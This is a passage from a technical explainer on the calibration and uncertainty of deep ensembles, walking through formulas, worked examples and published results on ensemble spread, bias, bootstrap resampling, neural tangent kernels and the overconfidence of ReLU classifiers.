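| 0.8 and 0.2, in either order | 0.5 | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 340 | 20 (6%) |

When both networks assign 0.8, two separate clues suggest the mushroom is edible, so the probability should be higher than either clue alone would justify. 94% of these mushrooms are edible, but the average is still 0.8, so the ensemble is underconfident even though both networks are calibrated.

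Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a general formula for this effect. It compares the actual squared error of a prediction with the squared error that the prediction itself implies. A probability $p$ implies an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. If the excess error is the actual squared error minus the implied one, a positive excess means overconfidence and a negative excess means underconfidence. For two classes,

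$$\text{ensemble's excess error} = \text{members' average excess error} - 2 \times \text{variance of the members' probabilities}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because disagreement makes the averaged prediction both more accurate than the members are on average and more uncertain in appearance. In the mushroom example, each network has an actual and an implied squared error of 0.160. Averaging lowers the actual error to 0.131 and raises the implied error to 0.189. Each change equals the variance of the two probabilities, averaged over all mushrooms, which is 0.029, so the gap between the two errors is twice the variance.

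The same formula holds in regression, where the implied squared error is the total predictive variance and the spread is the variance between members. It explains why the ensemble in the rush-hour example, whose learned variances were all optimal, overstated the expected squared error by twice the spread.

Zero excess error is a weaker condition than full calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. The mushroom example shows that the effect persists even when both members are fully calibrated.

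Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of several image collections, using small training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images, and found that the networks' average prediction was consistently less confident than their individual predictions. Averaging improved calibration when the networks were overconfident, as ordinary networks often are, but made it worse when they were already calibrated or underconfident.

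Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, are typically underconfident, and averaging them usually makes this worse. The same happened with other ways of averaging predictions. For Monte Carlo dropout with mixup on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error rose from 4.9% for individual models to 9.1% for their average. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from theory and tests on CIFAR-100, that calibrating the members is not enough because their average will be underconfident.

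### When each error occurs

The formula for excess error also implies that an ensemble is overconfident when its members' average excess error is more than twice the variance between their predictions. On familiar data, calibrated members have no excess error, so any disagreement makes the ensemble underconfident. On unfamiliar data, the members' errors usually grow faster than the uncertainty in their own outputs, and the ensemble stays calibrated only if their disagreement makes up the difference.

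On the snowy morning, the members' average squared error, ignoring noise, was about 225, but their learned variances were only 4. With the same average error, the spread would have had to be about 110, a standard deviation of ten and a half minutes, for the total predictive variance to be right. The actual standard deviation was about ten seconds.

An ensemble can become more overconfident as inputs get less familiar, even within an ordinary test set. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured each test image's distance from its nearest training image, using a separate network to judge similarity. Predictive entropy rose with this distance, but accuracy fell faster than confidence did. Overconfidence increased most in ensembles trained with little mixup.

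In ensembles without learned variances, such as the car ensemble and the 2017 squared-error ensemble, each member's implied error is zero, so all of its squared error counts as excess. These ensembles can therefore be overconfident even on familiar data.

Unfamiliar data does not always make ensembles overconfident. In the street-scene labelling task, the larger ensembles, trained only on artificial scenes, were slightly underconfident on real ones. Disagreement among the members must therefore have more than offset their overconfidence on average, though it may still have been too small on particular pixels.

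An ensemble can be underconfident overall without overestimating epistemic uncertainty. When both mushroom networks assign 80%, the mutual information, which is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, is zero, although a model that combined the two clues correctly would assign 94%.

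## Errors that all members share

On the snowy morning, the error that all three networks shared did not affect the spread, because it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. A short calculation shows how much of an ensemble's error the spread can miss for this reason.

### Why the spread misses shared error

Suppose someone could collect a fresh training set and train a new ensemble as often as they liked. At a given input, write member $m$'s mean prediction as

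$$\mu_m = f + b + e_m,$$

where $f$ is the true average outcome and $b$ is the bias, the average error over all these repetitions. The remaining error $e_m$ is zero on average and has variance $v$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the remaining errors of two members of the same ensemble. Leaving noise in the outcome aside, the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar\mu-f)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{Mv + M(M-1)rv}{M^2} = b^2 + rv + \frac{(1-r)v}{M}.$$

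The spread depends only on differences such as $e_1 - e_2$, which have variance $2(1-r)v$. Its expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = (1-r)v.$$

This holds for the unbiased estimate with divisor $M-1$. With divisor $M$, the result is smaller by the factor $1-1/M$.

Suppose five networks underestimate the duration of a drive by two minutes on average, so $b=-2$, with $v=1$ and $r=0.75$. The expected squared error is 4 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 4.8, while the expected spread is 0.25. The typical error is thus 2.2 minutes, but the spread corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes. The table shows other cases with $v=1$.

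| Size of bias | Correlation | Members | Expected squared error | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 4.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 100 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

Adding 95 members barely reduces the error, because averaging shrinks only the last term of the formula. The top two rows show the opposite problem, where the spread is larger than the squared error of the members' average. This happens when members have no bias and make largely independent errors.

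A related identity needs no assumptions about bias or correlation. With divisor $M$ for the spread, any set of predictions satisfies

$$(\bar\mu-f)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-f)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

In the five-network example, the members' average squared error is 5, the spread with this divisor is 0.2, and the difference is again 4.8. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the last term, averaged over inputs, the ambiguity. It is subtracted because it is the amount by which averaging reduces the error, not the error that remains. On the snowy morning, averaging reduced a squared error of 225 by only 0.03.

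Researchers can measure the ambiguity on unlabelled data, but they need labelled data to measure the members' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore estimated the ensemble's error by combining the ambiguity with cross-validation, which tests networks on examples held out from their training.

### Where the correlation comes from

Members trained separately on one dataset have independent random seeds, the numbers that fix their initial weights and data order. For a fixed dataset, their predictions are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. They are correlated only because a different dataset would have shifted all of them together. The covariance $rv$ between two members is thus the data variance, and the remainder $(1-r)v$ is the procedural variance. Substituting these into the formula gives

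$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{data variance} + \frac{\text{procedural variance}}{M}.$$

The spread among members estimates only the procedural variance, not divided by $M$. It omits the bias and the data variance, which together make up the shared error.

### Three sources of shared error

#### A limited model class

If no network of the chosen kind can represent the true function, all members learn similar wrong functions. This happened when Abbas and colleagues trained small networks on a noiseless curve. In the same experiment, an ensemble of large networks had appropriately high variance outside the training range.

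The medium-sized network had a single layer of 2,048 units, which is probably enough to represent the curve, since it has only about a dozen peaks and troughs. After 300 passes through 5,000 examples, the network still fitted only parts of the curve, and other learning rates gave similar results. In practice, the model class therefore consists of the functions that training reaches, which may be far fewer than the architecture allows.

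#### Regularisation

Regularisation techniques, such as early stopping and weight decay (which penalises large weights), reduce the variance of a network's predictions but add bias. Jiménez and colleagues argue that this bias deserves more attention in deep learning, because sufficiently large networks can represent almost any function but always need some regularisation to learn from a finite dataset.

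Suppose a network estimates how many minutes roadworks add to a journey. Without regularisation, the estimate is right on average and has a variance of 4. Regularisation shrinks every estimate by a fifth, which lowers the variance to 2.56. If the true delay is two minutes, the bias is 0.4 minutes, and the expected squared error falls from 4 to 2.72. If the true delay is ten minutes, the bias is two minutes, and the error rises from 4 to 6.56. The variance falls by 36% in both cases, so it does not reflect the increased error in the second.

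#### The common training set

All members also share the sampling error in their training data. If most recorded trips on one road happened to be during the school holidays, every member would underestimate driving times there. A new sample would probably correct this, so the error is part of the data variance. If the recording system works only during the holidays, every new sample will have the same gap, and the error is bias.

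### Measuring the missing variance

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much variance an ensemble leaves out by simulating the repetitions that the formula assumes. Their outcomes follow

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $x^4$. Below $x=0.4$ there is almost no noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations. Above 0.4 it falls smoothly, while the noise grows. The inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 18% of them below 0.4. With 100 training examples, the networks therefore see little more than two points per oscillation.

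The researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different initial weights on each. They used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference for the sum of data and procedural variance. They compared eight methods against this reference, including a deep ensemble of ten networks all trained on one dataset. Every network in the ensemble and the reference had four hidden layers of 100 units and output a mean and a noise variance.

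The table shows some of the results, averaged over test inputs. "Average bias" is the average deviation from the true curve. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights around a single trained network.

| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Average bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Average bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
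| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture procedural variance but not data variance. The ensemble's spread was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and about a third with 500. When they removed the data variance from the reference, the ensemble's spread came much closer to it.

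But data variance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers report that procedural variance exceeded data variance at almost all inputs. If this was true with 100 examples, more than half of the 0.041 was procedural, which is about three times the ensemble's spread. The ensemble's result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Training time may also have contributed to the gap, because the reference networks made 500 passes through the data, whereas the settings listed for the ensembles include 50 and 250 passes.

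The paper's claim that all methods fall below the reference also doesn't fit its table, where the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are far above it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates to the methods failing to learn the function from so few examples.

The ensemble's bias was larger than its variance. The paper compares the two directly, although bias is in the units of the outcome and variance is in squared units. Squaring the average bias of 0.147 gives about 0.022, three times the variance of 0.007. With 500 examples, the squared average bias is 0.010 and the variance is 0.004. The mean squared bias is at least as large as the squared average bias, because an average of squares is never below the square of the average.

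Most of the bias arose in the oscillating region, where the members all fitted similar curves that were too smooth. Their learned variances included the resulting error, in line with the optimum derived earlier, $\tau^2+(f-\mu)^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the true noise variance. The paper's main text has $y$ instead of $f$, which would count the noise twice, but its appendix has the correct form. Larger datasets reduced the spread between members without removing the bias in this region, so the ensemble became more confident in predictions that were still wrong.

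### A check on taxi journeys

In a second test, Jiménez and colleagues used 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict the logarithm of trip duration from 14 inputs. They split the trips into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. They compared the variance across all 500 networks with the spread of a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips.

The published averages imply a total reference variance of 0.0129, made up of 0.0096 procedural and 0.0033 data variance. The ensemble's variance was 0.0083, which is 86% of the procedural part and 64% of the total. As a share of trip duration, the standard deviation was about 9% for the ensemble and about 11% for the reference. According to the paper's text, the ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of test trips, although a figure caption implies 70%.

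Even the data variance of 0.0033 may be too high, because an average over five networks still contains a fifth of their procedural variance. Unless the researchers corrected for this, part of the variation between subsets was procedural.

A coverage test would barely detect the shortfall. The average learned variance was 0.1222, so replacing the ensemble's spread with the full reference variance would increase the total predictive variance by less than 4%.

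The taxi data provide less evidence about bias, because the true average duration of a trip is unknown. The researchers approximated the true noise with the learned variances of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. Their average was 0.1218, almost the same as for the ensemble trained on 1% of the data. The two estimates differed more on trips where the networks seemed more biased. But any error that persists with all the data affects both estimates, so this comparison can't detect it.

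### Resampling the data

The obvious way to include data variance is to give every member a different dataset. Since fresh data are rarely available, the bootstrap imitates them by drawing $N$ examples at random from the $N$ available, putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples then appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a given example appears at least once is

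$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63.2\%.$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training members on bootstrap samples (bagging) worsened their results, although they published no numbers. They argue that bagging suits models with no randomness of their own, such as those with a single best solution. Neural networks can reach many solutions from different starting weights, so they don't need resampling to differ.

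Bagging made ensembles worse in most later tests, but the reason is unclear. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports worse ensembles in all its bagging experiments and attributes this to the training examples missing from each member's sample. In reinforcement learning, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports a similar loss when each member had a 75% chance of receiving any given piece of experience. This also reduced the effective size of the training batches, and the study could not identify the exact cause.

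Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested the missing-examples explanation. They found that bootstrap ensembles were no better than simpler baselines even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples, and they question whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

Another version of the bootstrap keeps every example but gives each a random weight from a Dirichlet distribution. Jain and Bates, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, chose it because they expected networks to learn better when no example is missing, but accuracy still fell. On CIFAR-10, individual networks trained on reweighted data averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 51% and 55%.

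Unequal weights may explain this loss. A common measure of effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. For large datasets, it is about $N/2$ both with Dirichlet weights and with the ordinary bootstrap, where $w_i$ is the number of times example $i$ appears. So although Dirichlet weighting keeps every example, it still loses information by weighting them unequally.

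Resampling also did not increase the spread in the experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, whose bootstrap members each trained on 60% of the data. On the simulated curve, the variance was 0.006 for the bootstrap ensemble and 0.007 for the deep ensemble. On the taxi data, it was 0.0082 for the bootstrap ensemble and 0.0083 for the deep ensemble. This is surprising if data variance was a quarter of the total, as the taxi reference suggests, because resampling should have added some of that variance to the bootstrap ensemble.

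Even a perfect bootstrap would not change the bias. In the example with a two-minute bias, it would raise the expected spread from 0.25 to 1, but the bias alone adds 4 to the squared error. On the noiseless curve, Abbas and colleagues also tried bootstrapping on ensembles with prior functions, and the variance still did not reflect the errors of the smaller networks. Resampling also cannot supply examples that the dataset lacks. If the dataset contains only dry mornings, so will every bootstrap sample.

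### A frequentist case for deep ensembles

Jain and Bates judge deep ensembles more favourably. They argue that ensembles work because they capture the largest part of a theoretically justified estimate of epistemic uncertainty. That estimate is the Bayesian mutual information, which averages over the posterior instead of over ensemble members.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Their first theorem approximates the mutual information when the number of training examples $n$ is large. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is approximately

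$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The same variance therefore counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 if $p$ is 0.5 and 0.026 if $p$ is 0.95.

The second theorem concerns a bootstrap estimate of mutual information, calculated by refitting the model to many resampled datasets and treating the refitted models as an ensemble. For both versions of the bootstrap, the ratio between this estimate and the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 at every test input as $n$ grows.

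The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- Some setting of the model's parameters gives the true distribution exactly, and the training examples are independent draws from it.
- The data can identify that setting, and the model is smooth around it.
- The prior gives positive density to the parameters near the truth.
- For the second theorem, every refit must come very close to the best fit for its resampled data.

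Assuming correct specification rules out a model class too limited to contain the true function. Identifiability fails for ordinary neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and that results for large $n$ may not hold for small datasets.

The theorems justify training members on resampled data, but not varying only their random seeds. If training always finds almost exactly the best fit, and the data determine a single setting of the parameters, members with different seeds make almost the same predictions. Under the theorem's assumptions, a deep ensemble would therefore capture a vanishing share of the mutual information. In the paper's logistic regression example, 100 bootstrap fits closely matched 100 samples from the posterior, but fully trained members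 of a deep ensemble of such models would not disagree at all.

#### The experiments

To connect the theorem with deep ensembles, Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into two parts. The resampling part measures how much predictions vary between resampled datasets after averaging over seeds. The seed part measures how much predictions vary between seeds on the same resampled dataset. These parts are the classification counterparts of data variance and procedural variance, respectively.

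The researchers estimated both parts on four tasks. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on a shrunken version of ImageNet. For 900 photographs of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one, and for 120,000 news articles, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model. They made $B$ resampled datasets, trained an ensemble of $B$ networks on each, and compared the results with an ordinary deep ensemble of $B$ networks. The two ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across test examples.

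| Task | Networks per ensemble | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on every task, and the deep ensemble captured most of it. The ensemble appears to have captured roughly 54% of the bootstrap estimate on the skin lesions and 78% on CIFAR-10, based on dividing its estimate by the sum of both parts.

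These shares are probably too low. As with the taxi data, averaging over a limited number of seeds leaves some seed variation in the resampling part. When uncertainty is small, this raises the ratio of the resampling part to the seed part by about $1/B$. Subtracting $1/B$ lowers the ratio from 0.21 to 0.11 on CIFAR-10, from 0.50 to 0.25 on ImageNet and from 0.55 to 0.45 on the skin lesions. However, the CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes, and longer training might have changed the balance between seeds and data.

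Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. This makes sense with only one network, but averaging soon removes most of the procedural variance. If the skin-lesion ratio of 0.45 also applies to variances, ten networks reduce the procedural term from 1 to 0.1 and leave the data term at 0.45. More data would then help more than additional networks, and in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, more data reduced both terms.

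### Whether the two papers conflict

Both papers find that a deep ensemble mainly captures the effect of random seeds, and that this effect is usually larger than that of resampling the data. Jain and Bates describe the other paper's findings as similar to their own. An ensemble that measures 64% of the variance can be described both as capturing "the majority" and as "fundamentally incomplete".

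Jiménez and colleagues count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, and they could measure it because they knew the true curve. Jain and Bates instead try to estimate a Bayesian quantity under assumptions that exclude a systematically wrong model, and none of their experiments compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its averaged prediction.

Their ratios nevertheless help to explain errors like those in the car-aerodynamics test. In those noise-free simulations, the squared error was about 4.7 times the spread, even after the correction for the ensemble's small size. If the members had no bias, this ratio would be

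$$\frac{\text{data variance}}{\text{procedural variance}} + \frac{1}{5}.$$

If the ratio of data to procedural variance is 0.55, the highest in the four classification tasks, the result is only 0.75. Bias would then account for more than four fifths of the squared error. The estimate is rough because the car networks may have a different ratio. But they would have no bias only if the ratio were about 4.5, eight times the highest value that Jain and Bates measured.

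## Why members can agree far from the training data

Far from the training data, a prediction depends on how the network extrapolates. Networks with the same architecture and training often extrapolate similarly, even when they start from different weights.

### An example with eleven points

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) demonstrates this with eleven training points. The inputs run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The outcome is 5 at the last input and 0 at the other ten. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network's prediction consists of straight pieces, so it continues as a straight line beyond its outermost bend.

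A plain ensemble, whose members differ only in their random starting weights, fitted all eleven points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A member whose output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0.8$ to 5 at $x=1$, and continues along that line, predicts 30 at $x=2$. A network that stays at 0 until $x=0.9$ and then rises in a straight line also fits the points, but it would predict 55 at $x=2$. The members agreed because training took them to similar curves, even though the data allowed others.

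A bootstrapped ensemble, in which each member trains on its own resample of the data, had a large spread to the right of the points but almost none to the left. With standard resampling, each member has a $(10/11)^{11}$, or about 35%, chance of missing the last point. Members that miss it train only on zeros and predict roughly 0 at $x=2$. If the others predict 30, the standard deviation there is about 14. On the left, every resample contains only zeros, so all members fit a flat line and extend it.

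Whether the tiny spread on the left is an underestimate depends on the prior. On the right, the outcome jumped from 0 to 5 within a distance of 0.2, and the data do not exclude a similar jump just below −1. If the prior allowed for such a jump, the Bayesian posterior would have a larger variance there. Osband and colleagues worry about this problem in reinforcement learning. If an agent has only ever received zero reward, all members may predict zero everywhere, and the agent then has no reason to explore.

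Straight-line extrapolation also limits how fast the spread can grow. Suppose three members fit the cubic curve from the 2017 experiments up to $x=4$, where it reaches 64, and continue with slopes of 44, 48 and 52. At $x=6$ their standard deviation is 6.5 and the error of their average is 56. At $x=10$ the standard deviation is 19.6 and the error is 648. The members disagree more at $x=10$, but the error has grown from about 9 standard deviations to 33.

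### What remains of the random starting function

For very wide networks, a formula gives the amount of disagreement that remains among ensemble members after training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses it to compare deep ensembles with Bayesian posteriors.

The formula starts from a single training step. Let $f(x)$ be the network's prediction at input $x$, and suppose the network takes a small step to reduce its squared error on a training example $(x', y')$. The step changes the weights, and these also affect the prediction at $x$. With learning rate $\eta$, the new prediction is approximately

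$$f(x) + \eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,(y'-f(x')), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how far a training step at one input moves the prediction at another. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training.

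Let $X$ stand for all the training inputs, $Y$ for their outcomes and $f_0$ for the random function that the network computes before training. After complete training on squared error, a member predicts

$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y}_{\text{fixed mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{what remains of the starting function}}.$$

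All members share the first part. The second part is the starting function minus the kernel's best reconstruction of it from its values at the training inputs, and it is zero at those inputs.

With a single training example, the formula depends on only one ratio, $a = \Theta(x,x')/\Theta(x',x')$, which is the influence of the training input $x'$ on the new input $x$. Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and the training outcome is 10, so the fixed mean at the new input is 6. If a member initially predicts 0.5 at the training input and 0.4 at the new one, its initial predictions add 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the mean, and after training it predicts 6.1 at the new input. Another member starts at −0.5 and −0.4 and ends at 5.9.

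The training outcomes affect only the fixed mean, so the spread of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the outcomes. Multiplying every outcome by 1,000 would multiply the mean by 1,000 and leave the spread unchanged. The spread comes entirely from the starting functions, so it also depends on how the engineer draws the initial weights.

### The variance that the starting function lacks

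Before training, the predictions of an infinitely wide network at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let $K(x,x')$ be their covariance. For one training example, the variance of the trained members is

$$K(x,x) - 2a\,K(x,x') + a^2 K(x',x').$$

A Bayesian posterior with the same mean has prior covariance $\Theta$ instead of $K$, and its variance is

$$\Theta(x,x) - a\,\Theta(x,x').$$

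The two expressions would be equal if $K=\Theta$, but $\Theta$ is larger. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so $\Theta$ sums the contributions from all of them. The final layer contributes exactly $K$, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. The random starting function therefore has only part of the variance that the posterior requires.

The gap is easy to calculate for a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Suppose that the weights have the usual scaling, which keeps the variance $q$ of the units' inputs the same from layer to layer. A ReLU removes the negative half of its inputs, which halves their mean square, and the scaling of the weights multiplies it by 2 again. The output therefore also has variance $K(x,x)=q$. For the tangent kernel, each layer of weights adds $q$ and passes on the contribution of the layers before it. That contribution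 also gains a factor of 2 from the weights and loses half because a ReLU has a slope of 1 for only half of its inputs:

$$\Theta^{(1)} = q, \qquad \Theta^{(l+1)} = q + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\Theta^{(l)}.$$

A network with $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ layers of weights, so

$$\Theta(x,x) = (L+1)\,K(x,x).$$

The starting function has half the required variance with one hidden layer and a fifth with four. With four layers, its standard deviation is 45% of the required value.

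This ratio applies before training. The next table shows the variance after training a network with one hidden layer on a single example. The variance is in units of $K(x,x)$ and is given at inputs that have the same length as the training input but point in other directions. At an angle of $\varphi$ radians from the training input, the two kernels in these units are $K = (\sin\varphi + (\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi)/\pi$ and $\Theta = K + (1-\varphi/\pi)\cos\varphi$.

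| Angle to the training input | Posterior with prior $K$ | Plain ensemble | Posterior with prior $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.95 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the top row, the members have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. Members that agree at the training input therefore also agree at every input in the same direction, however far away. Both posteriors also have zero variance at these inputs, because they are based on the same assumption. In all other directions, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

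He and colleagues prove that the order of the last three columns holds in general for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. At every input, the posterior with prior $\Theta$ has at least as much variance as an infinitely large plain ensemble, which has at least as much as the posterior with prior $K$. The theorem supports the claim that ensembles are overconfident only if $\Theta$ is the right prior. The ensemble is slightly too uncertain compared with the posterior with prior $K$, which describes the random functions that the networks start from.

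To reach the larger variance, He and colleagues add a random function to each member and keep it fixed during training. It is

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the member's starting weights and $\theta^*$ is a second random draw of weights with those of the final layer set to zero. In a very wide network, $\delta$ has covariance $\Theta-K$, exactly the missing part. They call the result a Bayesian deep ensemble. In a test with 20 noisy points from the curve $x\sin x$, grouped in two clusters, they could calculate the exact posterior. The variance of 20 corrected networks matched it, while a plain ensemble was more confident and, away from the clusters, overconfident about the true curve.

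### Members with different kernels

Real networks have finite width, so the kernel differs a little from member to member. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance accordingly:

$$\text{variance} \approx V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{kernel}} + V_{\text{both}} + \text{covariance term}.$$

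The first term is the variance that would remain if all members had the same average kernel but different starting functions. The second is the variance of members with different kernels and no starting function. The third comes from the interaction of the two. All terms except $V_{\text{start}}$ shrink in proportion to 1/width.

The effect of the kernel differences depends on the training outcomes, unlike that of the starting functions. If every outcome is zero, $V_{\text{kernel}}$ is zero at every input. This would be the case for the agent that has never received a reward.

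The terms also respond to different kinds of unfamiliarity. Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 networks on points arranged as a star in a plane. $V_{\text{start}}$ varied with an input's distance from the data, while $V_{\text{kernel}}$ varied with its angle to the data. An input far away but in the same direction as some training points could therefore have a small $V_{\text{kernel}}$.

They then isolated the two main sources of disagreement in ordinary trained networks. To keep only the kernel differences, they subtracted each member's starting function from its predictions. To keep only the starting functions, they gave all members the same initial weights and added a different fixed random function to each. For networks trained on MNIST digits, the AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, was 0.974 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.988 with starting functions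 alone and 0.924 with kernel differences alone. For small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.557 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.455 with starting functions alone and 0.554 with kernel differences alone.

An AUROC of 0.455 is worse than random, so variance from starting functions can tend to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, removing the starting functions improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets. These networks may be far from meeting the theory's conditions, and AUROC does not show whether any of the variances were large enough.

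### Classifiers that grow more certain with distance

In classification, ensemble members can differ considerably and still give the same confident answer. This is explained by a theorem about single networks from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018).

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line away from the origin therefore eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, every score changes at a constant rate along the line, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit, and the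 probability of that class approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, only moves the effect farther from the training data.

The effect does not occur in radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. The scores all approach zero far from the data, so every class ends up with nearly the same probability. An ensemble of such networks would have high predictive entropy there but almost no mutual information.

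Far from the training data in a given direction, the members of an ensemble of ReLU classifiers agree if the same class's score rises fastest in every member, even if the rates are not similar. Suppose three members classify mushrooms by cap width, and mushrooms with wider caps were more often poisonous in the training data. The members compute the log-odds of "poisonous" as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 times (width − 10), with width in centimetres.

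| Width of cap | Log-odds of "poisonous" | Probabilities of "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 65%, 69%, 73% |
| 60 cm | 15, 20, 25 | all above 99.9999% |

If the 60 cm mushroom belongs to an edible species absent from the data, all three members wrongly classify it as poisonous. Their log-odds have a standard deviation of 4.1. In regression, a spread like this would show up as disagreement between the members, but here the softmax function converts all three log-odds to probabilities close to 1. The predictive entropy and the mutual information are therefore both close to zero.

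Members disagree far from the training data only if some of the slopes have opposite signs. At such distances, each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so the mutual information is close to the entropy of the members' vote. With five members, that entropy is 0 bits for a vote of 5 to 0, 0.72 bits for 4 to 1 and 0.97 bits for 3 to 2.

All members agree more often when the training data push their slopes more strongly toward the same class. If the difference in slope between two classes follows a Gaussian across members, with mean $g$ and standard deviation $s$, a member predicts the favoured class with probability $\Phi(g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Five members all agree 6% of the time when $g/s=0$, 42% when $g/s=1$, and 89% when $g/s=2$. Moving further from the data doesn't change these rates, because distance multiplies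 $g$ and $s$ equally. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a member that disagrees, but at $g/s=2$ the mutual information of even an infinite ensemble is only 0.16 bits.

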